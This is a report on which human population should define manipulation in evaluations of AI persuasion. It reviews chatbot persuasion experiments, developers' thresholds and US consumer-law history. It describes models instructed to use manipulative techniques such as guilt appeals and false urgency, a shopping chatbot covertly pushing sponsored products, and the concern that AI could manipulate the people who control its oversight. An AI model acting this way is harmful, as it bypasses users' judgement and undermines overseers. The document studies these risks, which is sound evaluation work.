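# Which Human Population Should Define Manipulation in Evaluations of AI Persuasion

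## What does choosing a population for a manipulation evaluation involve?

A manipulation evaluation tests how far an AI system, usually a chatbot, can change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement. Some developers now report such tests when they release a model, since people ask chatbots about their savings, their health and public policy. In a typical design, some volunteers talk with the model, others read fixed material on the same subject, and the evaluators compare the two groups. The result describes those volunteers and may not hold for other people, such as a widower who talks to the chatbot every night or a gambler in debt. Choosing a population involves deciding whether these people's reactions count.

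The reference population is the group of people whose reactions determine whether a system counts as manipulative. An evaluator can choose this group deliberately or use whoever signs up. Either way, the population can determine the result, since the same model behaving the same way can pass with one population and fail with another.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. A doctor who takes a hesitant patient through the trial results is persuading, and so is a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, as the salesman's does. The doctor instead uses what philosophers call rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is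 one kind of manipulation, but a guilt trip can manipulate someone without a false statement.

These are working definitions, and philosophers have not settled on any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) classifies most accounts of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, trickery, or pressure. All three face counterexamples. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything qualifies. Requiring it to be hidden excludes nagging and peer pressure, because their targets know what is happening. Trickery covers misdirection but not emotional blackmail, while pressure does the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, describes the same disagreement among researchers who try to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

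The dispute affects whom to test, because the rival accounts of manipulation differ on who is susceptible. The encyclopedia's article suggests that if manipulation is mainly trickery, less intellectually sophisticated people are especially vulnerable. If it is mainly pressure, the vulnerable people are those in financial, social or emotional desperation. In that case, an evaluator who used a reasoning test to find susceptible volunteers would miss a clever, well-read person going through bankruptcy.

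### Counting techniques and measuring effects

Evaluators can measure two things, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. A grader reads the transcripts and counts the replies that contain, say, an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. Efficacy is how much the model's attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control condition such as reading fixed material.

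Propensity needs almost no reference population. A reply with an invented deadline contains an invented deadline whoever reads it. (Almost, because some definitions build the target in. The philosopher Joel Rudinow held that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness in the target, and on that view even a count of techniques depends on who is at the other end.)

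Efficacy, by contrast, depends on who is exposed to the AI. Researchers usually summarize it as the average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between people exposed to the AI and people in the control condition. A subgroup effect is the same difference calculated within one group, such as people over 75. The average can change when different people are included, even if the model stays the same. So anyone who judges manipulation by its effects has chosen a reference population, even if only by accepting whoever the recruitment platform supplies.

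An evaluator could try to avoid choosing a population by only counting a model's manipulative techniques, but a count does not measure the damage they do. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model attempts manipulation does not reliably predict how well it works. A list of known techniques can also miss new ones. The encyclopedia's article imagines an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever increases the behaviour its owner wants. Such an algorithm could arrive at influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though nobody did. Measuring effects might catch these. There is still a moral case for counting attempts, since many ethicists think manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or happens to do them good.

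### Easier to influence, or more to lose

Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence changes a particular person's beliefs or behaviour. Vulnerability also includes how badly the person would be harmed if the influence worked, so a trait or circumstance can make someone more vulnerable without making them easier to influence. The two often go together, but not always. For example, two people could each have a one-in-twenty chance of falling for a bad investment pitch, but one has a salary and thirty working years ahead, while the other is retired and lives on the savings at stake. They are equally susceptible, and a study that records only changed minds would give them the same score, even though the retired person would be harmed more by the loss.

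Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), come close to isolating the second half. They collected answers from three 2025 chatbots to ordinary questions about health and money. Professionals from those fields invented client profiles of low, medium and high vulnerability. The high-vulnerability profiles combined problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then rated the same answers twice for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user. The score fell to 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, and stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for users of low vulnerability. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbot could take them into account, but this did not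 close the gap.

The chatbots in this study were giving advice and had no instruction to persuade anyone, so the two-point drop mostly reflects what the users stood to lose. However, the drop is in a machine's ratings, not in measured outcomes for users, and the researchers did not validate those ratings against a large set of human judgements. The size of the gap therefore deserves little weight, but its direction deserves more because it was the same for all three chatbots and in both fields. Kempermann and colleagues also noticed that a grader who knows nothing about the user, as in the first round, falls back on an implicit average user. Nobody chose that reference population, and it produced the more reassuring score.

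The expected harm from manipulation depends on how likely the AI is to cause someone to make a bad decision and how much that decision would harm them. An evaluator who promises to "include vulnerable users" has to say which of these factors makes them vulnerable, because each requires different volunteers and different measurements.

### Four candidates

Average users are the obvious candidate, but the term is ambiguous. It can refer to the mean effect over everyone who uses the system, which a few very susceptible people would raise slightly. It can also refer to the median effect, meaning the effect on a typical user, which those few people would not change.

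A second candidate is the ordinary member of a vulnerable group, such as the ordinary teenager or the ordinary person with a terminal illness. The evaluator measures the model's average effect on that group and judges the model by it. The group must be one that evaluators can define and recruit, and an average over this smaller population still doesn't show how the model affects its most easily led members.

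An evaluator can instead study the most susceptible individuals, whatever group they belong to. This option is closest to what most people worry about with manipulative machines, but it is the hardest to put into practice. The same person can't both have a conversation and not have it, so the evaluator has to infer the effect on individuals from comparisons between groups. The tail of the distribution also has no natural cutoff. The evaluator might look at the most susceptible 1% or the most susceptible 0.01%, and there is always someone whom any model, however scrupulous, would mislead.

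For some risks, the relevant people are those whose decisions bind others, such as a minister, a military commander or an engineer who can switch off an AI system's safeguards. They may be no easier to influence than anyone else, and may personally lose nothing if they are manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its concerns that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight. An evaluation of that risk needs to measure how the model can influence the few people who control oversight, and the reactions of a million ordinary users are almost irrelevant to it.

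### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. The figures here are invented, and "risk" means how much the AI raises people's chance of making a harmful decision, compared with what that chance would be without it.

| Group | Users | Extra risk for each user | Extra harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| More susceptible users | 40,000 | 8% | 3,200 |
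| Most susceptible users | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1.67% | 16,700 |

Suppose that a regulator or the developer sets a 5% limit on the risk of a harmful decision. The same model, having the same conversations, can pass or fail depending on which users are counted. Averaged over all users, the risk is 1.67%, and the model passes. Averaged over the two riskier groups together, it is 14.4% (7,200 harmful decisions among 50,000 people), and the model fails. Among the most susceptible users, it is 40%, eight times the limit.

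With groups of these sizes, a 5% limit on the average cannot protect the most susceptible users. If the risk in the last group rose from 40% to 100%, so that the chatbot led every one of those 10,000 people into a harmful decision, the overall figure would rise only to 2.27%, and the model would still pass.

Harm outside the tail matters too. The riskier 5% of users suffer 43% of the harm, but the other 57% falls on ordinary users, who each faced a risk of one in a hundred. If the developer removed all the extra risk for the two riskier groups, 9,500 harmful decisions would remain. A second chatbot with a flat risk of 4.9% for everyone would pass all three tests but cause 49,000 harmful decisions, nearly three times as many as the first.

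In epidemiology, Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished a "high-risk" approach, which protects susceptible individuals, from a population approach, which lowers everyone's risk. One of Rose's examples is Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 have the lowest individual risk but have half of the affected babies because there are so many of these mothers, while mothers of 40 and over have only 13%. Rose thought that the two approaches do not usually compete, and the same seems true for manipulation evaluations. A limit on the average and a limit on the worst-off group catch different failures, so neither can replace the other.

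The example makes the evaluator's task look easier than it is in two ways. First, it counts every harmful decision as equally bad. If a bad decision harms people in the riskier groups twice as much as it harms everyone else, their share of the total harm rises from 43% to about 60%, a majority. Second, the example assumes that someone knows who the 10,000 are. In practice they are not identified in advance, and an evaluator who tests a cross-section of users gets a result close to the bottom row of the table.

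### Why consumer law is a useful comparison

Courts and regulators have been choosing reference populations for about a century, because laws against misleading sellers raise the question of whom they mislead. An early American case concerned labels suggesting that underwear was all wool when it was not, and whether they were misleading depended on whether they were judged by their effect on merchants or on consumers. In its 1921 ruling in *Winsted Hosiery Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the appeals court noted that the labels had not misled the trade, though some witnesses thought that part of the buying public might take the garments for pure wool. The manufacturer argued that even if consumers misunderstood a trade term, their confusion had no legal connection with unfair competition. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1922 because the labels deceived "a substantial portion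 of the purchasing public".

The modern American test for deception still depends on effects. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), which explains how the agency enforces the law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, whether or not it has actually misled anyone. Because that likelihood depends on the audience, the statement specifies a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, where a seller targets a particular group such as the terminally ill, an ordinary member of that group. An AI evaluator who judges a model by its effects also has to specify which people those effects are judged on.

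The comparison is limited because an advertisement does not adapt to its reader. Every shopper who picked up the underwear saw the same label, so a court could ask how different people would respond to it. A chatbot writes each message in response to what the user has just told it. It may try flattery on one person and alarm on another, or drop an argument that is failing. Susceptible and average users therefore differ both in how they react and in what the chatbot tells them. A test on average users can miss the second difference, because the words that would have worked on a susceptible user may never appear in the transcripts.

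## Whom do current AI manipulation studies test?

Current AI manipulation studies mostly test crowd-workers, people who do surveys and other short tasks for money through an online platform. Crowd-workers are quick to recruit and can give informed consent. The largest study so far had almost 77,000 of them. But they are also adults who are comfortable online, read and write well, and have time to spare.

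### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country they ran experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two food supplements. About a third then read information cards slanted towards one option. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it followed a hidden instruction to promote one option. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques with half of this group. For the other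 half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Afterwards participants marked their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The other used up some of a small bonus, which they could donate, invest or exchange for a trial of the supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

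This gave four yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards promoted. It counted as strengthened if someone who started on the promoted side, or exactly in the middle, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The other two outcomes were whether someone took the free action and whether they took the paid one.

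Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched their preferred fund after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.44. It is larger than the ratio between the shares of people who switched, which were 65% and 35%.

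In each cell below, the first odds ratio is for the model with instructions to manipulate and the second for the model without them.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Free action | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Paid action | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

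† The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference from the cards.

The model changed what people thought more than what they did, and it had the most influence in finance. It had little influence in health, where, without manipulative instructions, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards used as a control. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were much more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects, so the model was compared with a stronger control. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. These results don't show that people resist manipulation about their health, because a low odds ratio can come from the model, the control condition or the group of people tested.

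To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions of the model differed significantly on only 3 of the 12 outcomes in the table, and on none of the policy outcomes. The percentages are rough, because the grading model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on harder ones.

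Propensity, such as how often a model invents a deadline, may also depend on whom the model is talking to. When language models played the participants, the two rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers attributed this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, though they were also freer to prompt the model aggressively when no human was reading.

### Are people in India easier to manipulate?

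Akbulut and colleagues compared India, the UK and the US on every outcome and concluded that findings from one country do not necessarily generalise to another. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, as did 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US.

This result cannot establish that susceptibility differs between countries, because the test compared raw outcome rates rather than the model's effect over the control. According to the appendix, the researchers pooled the people in each country who had talked to the model with those who had only read the cards. They then compared the share of each pool that flipped a belief, signed a petition and so on.

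Suppose that in one country 40% of people sign a petition after reading the cards and 50% sign after talking to the AI, while in another country the figures are 20% and 30%. If two thirds of each sample talked to the AI, the pooled rates are 47% and 27%. With a thousand people in each sample, that difference is highly significant, even though the AI added ten percentage points in both countries. The test can also miss a real difference. With the same split, a country where the AI has no effect and 30% sign either way would have a pooled rate of 30%, and so would a country where the AI raises the rate from 15% to 37.5%.

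The Indian results seem to reflect, at least partly, a difference in base rates. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to take both the free and the paid action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to sign and spend regardless of what they had read. The tasks also differed. Participants in India considered different policies, played for a bonus in rupees, and chose between funds that promised higher returns in a good year.

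A proper test of susceptibility would calculate the odds ratio against the cards separately for each country and check whether the ratios differ. Behaviour in the study plainly varies by country, which is a good reason to test in several. But until someone compares those ratios, the results don't justify ranking countries by how easily AI manipulates their people.

The study does not examine vulnerable groups either. Participants answered questions about AI literacy and, depending on the topic, about financial literacy, attitudes to risk or concern for their health. These traits might well affect how much an investment pitch persuades someone, but they are very different from vulnerabilities such as debt or bereavement. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work, and they name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that still need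 study.

### The large persuasion studies

Most other large experiments measure persuasion of any kind, manipulative or not. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for positions on British political issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots campaigned for election candidates. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones.

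Two large studies followed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counted real petition signatures and donations.

| Study | Participants | Headline measure |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 crowd-workers in the UK, the US and India | Odds of changing a view or acting on it, against slanted cards |
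| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 UK adults from the platform Prolific | Points moved on a 100-point scale of agreement, against no persuasive conversation |
| Lin and colleagues | Over 2,300 people in the US, with further experiments in Canada and Poland | Points moved on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,242 people from Prolific in the main study, 888 of them quiz takers | Share of answers that followed the persuader |
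| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations | The AI's effect compared with that of expert humans |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | 14,779 UK adults | Effect on signatures and donations |

These measures are not interchangeable. In the quiz, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards a wrong answer 46% of the time. Quiz takers with no persuader got 30% of their answers wrong, so about two thirds of those wrong answers would have happened anyway. The model lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 70% to 55%, which is about twice the drop that human persuaders caused.

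Even within one study, the headline depends on whom the researchers count. In an average condition, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start, the shift was 15.2 points. A limit of 10 points would therefore pass the model on one population and fail it on the other. (Part of the gap is mechanical, since people who already agree have less room to move.)

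Lin and colleagues found a similar split. Chatbots that backed a participant's own candidate had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The widely reported shift of almost four points was among opponents, but accounts differ on which voters moved that far. Science News reports that it was Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot, while Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris one.

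The studies also differed in what participants knew. Those in the candidate study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. In the contest with expert humans, nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A warning is a defence that users at home may lack, so testing people who were warned could make a model look safer than it is.

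Commercial settings come closer to what most people mean by manipulation, because the persuader has something to hide. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found large effects on people with no particular reason to be vulnerable. When a shopping chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% with an ordinary search page and 26.8% with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored products first. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot said they had noticed any bias.

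### Who is missing

None of these experiments set out to test children. Hackenburg and colleagues required participants to be at least 18 and fluent in English, and they turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. A writing test suits a study of typed conversations, but it will exclude many people with dementia, a learning disability or poor literacy. The comprehension quiz in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments may do the same, since participants must work out their payout under various market returns. People who are rarely online are also unlikely to join a crowd-working platform.

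People in crisis are a different case because no rule excludes them. A sample of 77,000 adults must contain some who are recently bereaved, deep in debt or seriously depressed. But unless researchers ask about these circumstances, they can't identify those participants or separate their reactions from the average. Studies can also miss the moments when a participant is struggling, since someone may take surveys on a good afternoon but turn to a chatbot at three in the morning. The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted nine minutes on average, and participants had nothing at stake.

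These studies also do not test the officials, commanders and engineers whose decisions bind others. One study includes experts, but as the persuaders.

These experiments cannot confirm that the results for crowd-workers are a lower limit for the wider population. Some of the groups missing from the samples may plausibly be easier to influence, but some features of the experiments tend to make participants easier to influence than they would be in ordinary life. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, whereas a real investor can look up the fund or call a relative. Crowd-workers are also paid to keep listening to an argument that many people would abandon after two lines. The evidence supports little more than Liu and colleagues' caution that their participants may not fully represent the broader population and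 that effects may differ across demographic groups, levels of education and cultures.

### What developers' thresholds say about the population

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the level at which each requires extra safeguards. For manipulation, defining that level seems to require a reference population.

Google DeepMind has such a threshold, which it calls exploratory. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as a way to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. This description covers the model's capability and the severity of the harm, but does not specify whose beliefs count. The company bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so in practice the reference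 population is whoever signed up on the crowd-working platforms. King adds that the company is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as ones about deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible. That would extend testing to riskier situations, though not necessarily to more vulnerable people.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, each graded from "low" to "critical". OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium", as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations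 of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework and was missing from similar frameworks at other labs. By his account, Anthropic had no persuasion threshold at the time, and so no population defined for one. Anthropic had still measured persuasion, in a 2024 study that Liu and colleagues cite, and found that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last.

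Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It sets out tiers of capability, with examples, for every risk except manipulation, where OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory. The company has therefore not published a level at which a model would count as too manipulative. It is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons given in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* concern cyberattacks, not persuasion.

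OpenAI's definition sets no threshold, but it implies a population. It concentrates on influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion, so the relevant population is an electorate or a whole public. This makes it a poor fit for private harm. If a chatbot talked 10,000 isolated people out of $20,000 each, the total loss would be $200 million, spread over thousands of unconnected conversations. That falls short of the framework's example of severe harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

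OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing before it. One advantage of monitoring is that it covers actual users, including those whom no experiment would recruit. But conversation logs seldom record what users did next, and there is no control group to show what they would have done without the chatbot.

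## How did American and Canadian law choose between credulous and reasonable consumers?

American law first protected credulous consumers and later moved to reasonable ones. In the 1930s and 1940s, courts let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, ban claims that would fool only very trusting buyers. The agency began to abandon this approach in 1963, and by 1984 it had adopted the reasonable consumer as its standard. Debt-collection law and Quebec's consumer law kept a more credulous consumer as their standard, though judges limited how foolish that consumer could be.

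### The trusting and the credulous

In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), encyclopedia salesmen told people that the company had picked them, because of their standing, to receive a free set of books for advertising purposes. The salesmen said they would pay only for a loose-leaf updating service, at a "reduced" price of $69.50. In fact, $69.50 was the regular price of the books and updates together. The FTC ordered the sellers to stop, but an appeals court struck out part of the order because it doubted that anyone buying a set of books and ten years of updates would be "fatuous enough" to believe that the books were free.

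The U.S. Supreme Court restored the order. It reasoned that a statement experts can see through can still deceive people with less experience, and that buyers have no duty to suspect the honesty of those they deal with. "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious," the Court said. The evidence also showed that the appeals court had misjudged who falls for such schemes, since the witnesses included teachers, doctors and college professors from ten states.

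The Second Circuit, the New York appeals court that the justices had corrected, soon applied the lesson to cosmetics in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). The case concerned Rejuvenescence Cream, a make-up foundation that had brought in about $1 million in five years. Advertisements promised that it would restore the look of youth, but two medical experts testified that nothing known to science could do this. The company refused to reveal its formula and argued that no straight-thinking person would believe the claim, so it could deceive nobody. The court answered that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".

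The FTC did not present any customer who had been deceived, and the court did not require one, because a capacity to deceive was enough. The evidence of what buyers understood came from a dermatologist, who testified that the average woman, after all the talk of vitamins and hormones in magazines and on the radio, might take the product's name to promise a modern miracle. Since this testimony was about an average buyer, the FTC might well have won under a less protective test.

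In *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the FTC objected to advertisements that said the hair dye Clairol coloured hair permanently. The dye did permanently colour the hair it touched, but the FTC read the claim as a promise that new hair would also grow in the dyed colour. The Second Circuit thought it "scarcely possible" that any user could be so credulous. Only one witness supported the FTC's reading, after much prodding, and she did not believe it herself. The court still upheld the ban on the claim, because the law protects trusting consumers. It added that the ban would make little practical difference, since Clairol could still advertise that the dye permanently coloured the hair to which it was applied.

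*Gelb* also dealt with a minority defined by allergy rather than credulity. Clairol advertised one of its dyes as harmless, which was true for most people but not for those allergic to an ingredient. The court let the FTC require the advertisement itself to direct readers to the warning on the package, because customers at a beauty parlour might never see the package. Allergic and gullible customers are both rare, but only the allergic ones risked a rash by relying on a claim that was true for everyone else.

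### Danish pastry and the unsinkable swimmer

The FTC (1963) began to move away from the credulous-consumer standard in *Heinz W. Kirchner*, a case about Swim-Ezy, a flat rubber bladder that swimmers wore under a bathing suit and inflated through a tube. Its maker advertised it as "invisible" and said it made anyone unsinkable.

The FTC's lawyers attacked both claims, and the commissioners dismissed the charge about invisibility. They cited *Charles of the Ritz* and accepted that the agency must protect gullible people, but said that this principle stops being valid when taken to an absurd extreme. A few people might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker does not deceive the public by selling it. They wrote that a claim does not become deceptive just because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. Most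 buyers would take "invisible" to mean that other swimmers would not notice the device. The FTC's lawyers had not proved that claim false, since their main evidence was an unconvincing trial in which a coach put the device on two students.

But the FTC banned the claim about sinking, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964). Two swimming instructors explained that some people float with little effort, while others sink at once if they can't swim, even with full lungs. Because Swim-Ezy lifts the hips, it could push a non-swimmer's face under the water. The court said that even if most users would float, the maker could not promise this to all of them, because the consequences for the others "might be tragic".

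*Kirchner* protected one minority of consumers and not another, though people usually cite it for the pastry, which makes it look like a simple decision against protecting minorities. It did not protect buyers who took "invisible" literally, who were unusually easy to mislead but lost little. It protected buyers who sank, who could drown even if they were no more gullible than other buyers. In this report's terms, the second group was more vulnerable but not necessarily more susceptible.

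### The 1983 statement

*Kirchner* did not abolish the older test, and the FTC's decisions drew on both for the next twenty years. The agency then tried to settle the matter, partly for political reasons. According to Armstrong's *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, the FTC of the 1970s was activist, and James Miller, the economist President Reagan chose to chair it, wanted Congress to require evidence of consumer injury in deception cases. The chairman of the agency's House oversight committee asked for an analysis of the FTC's powers. The FTC replied in October 1983 with the Policy Statement on Deception, over the dissents of Commissioners Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey.

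Besides its reasonable-consumer test, the statement requires a deception to be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The practice must also be likely to mislead, while the older cases required only that a claim have a "tendency and capacity" to do so. The FTC presented the statement as a summary of existing decisions and reprinted the Danish pastry passage from *Kirchner* to show that companies are not liable for every misreading.

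According to the statement, reasonable consumers often skip the fine print and may read only the headline. The statement also quotes an earlier decision about a weight-loss product. That decision called dieting "bitter medicine" and described the promise of losing weight without it as a siren's call to people who need to slim. So wishful thinking can be reasonable if the circumstances explain it.

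The statement also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. This spares whoever has to prove deception most of the argument over which population to consider, because a seller who meant to create a false belief can hardly object that only a foolish consumer would have formed it.

### *Cliffdale* and the dissenters

The FTC first applied the new test in *Cliffdale Associates* (1984), a case about the Ball-Matic Gas Saver Valve, a car accessory that let extra air into the engine. As Quimbee's *Cliffdale Associates, Inc* recounts, the sellers claimed fuel savings of about 20% and said that every car needed one, although they knew of a *Consumer Reports* article that had found no significant gain from such devices. A laboratory test under the most favourable conditions found a maximum possible benefit far below the largest saving advertised.

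An administrative judge, who hears FTC cases first, had ruled against the sellers under the old "tendency and capacity" test, citing *Charles of the Ritz* among other authorities. The commissioners replaced that test with the one from the policy statement and still found the advertising deceptive. Cliffdale's claims would have misled sensible motorists as well as gullible ones.

Pertschuk and Bailey objected to the new test itself. According to Armstrong, they feared that it would create uncertainty, protect consumers less and make it harder for the FTC to bring cases. Pertschuk argued in *Cliffdale* that the test withdrew the law's protection from people who do not act reasonably. The objection is serious because a swindler may earn most of his money from those people.

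A land-sale case soon tested these fears. According to a Justice Department brief, the FTC accused the sellers of failing to disclose whether their plots were suitable for the advertised uses, and of selling land that had little or no value for those uses. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in 1982, before the policy statement. The commissioners then found against the sellers under the new test, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that result in 1986 in *Southwest Sunsites v. FTC*. The court agreed with the dissenters that the new test demanded more of the FTC, which now had to show that deception was probable rather than possible, and that it would affect reasonable consumers rather than just any consumers.

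Looking back, Armstrong concludes that the dissenters' concerns were "largely unfounded." The statement had by then stood for nearly four decades, and Fair (2019), in an outline of FTC advertising law, notes that another appeals court cited it with approval in a 1992 case against Kraft. Armstrong's verdict is plausible, but it comes from a deputy director of the advertising industry's self-regulatory body and isn't based on a count of cases. The FTC's wins under the new test show that it could still stop fraud aimed at the general public, but not which cases it never brought. It is harder to tell whether people with unusual beliefs lost protection, and *Kirchner* had already taken some of that protection away.

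### How many people make a significant minority?

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, reasonable consumers can interpret the same advertisement in different ways. In a footnote, the FTC says that an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and that misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough for deception. The footnote gives no percentage for this minority.

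When surveys came before them, tribunals had to decide what share of consumers counted as significant. Preston and Richards (1986) collected the figures in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*. Each percentage below is the share of people surveyed whose answers showed the misunderstanding at issue, usually because they took the advertising to make a disputed claim.

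| Case | Share | Did the tribunal treat it as enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola (1973) | 1 person in 13,000 | No |
| Firestone (1972), one claim | 1.4% | No |
| Bristol-Myers (1975), claim of no visible residue | 2–4% | No |
| Rhodes Pharmacal (1952) | 9% | Yes |
| Benrus Watch (1964) | 14% | Yes |
| Firestone (1972), safety claims | 10% or 15% | Yes |
| American Home Products (1981) | 17–25% | Yes |
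| Thompson Medical (1984) | 17–38% | Yes |
| Ford (1979) | 42% | Yes |
| Sun Oil (1974) | 62–65% | Yes |

In a case about its tyre safety claims, Firestone offered a survey in which 85% of people did not think its advertisement made the claims that the FTC alleged. The appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled the other 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public.

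The gap between 4% and 9% only reflects which surveys happened to reach a tribunal, and is not a legal boundary. The lowest accepted figures are also old. Pertschuk and Bailey, who wanted the more protective test, wrote in 1984 that 20% or 25% would generally be a substantial number, and that less could be enough if people risked physical injury or a large financial loss. Preston and Richards inferred that nobody at the FTC in the 1980s wanted to endorse figures such as 9%, though no one had explicitly rejected them.

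A trade association of advertising agencies thought even these figures were too low. It paid for a study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed 2,700 shoppers short television clips and asked them true-or-false questions about each one. The clips included news, speeches and entertainment as well as commercials, and the shoppers answered 30% of the questions wrongly. The argument was that if people misunderstand 30% of everything they watch, a regulator should blame an advertiser only for misunderstanding above that rate. If 40% of viewers misunderstood an advertisement, the advertiser would be responsible for only 10 percentage points, and Firestone would not be responsible for any of the 15% who misunderstood its claims.

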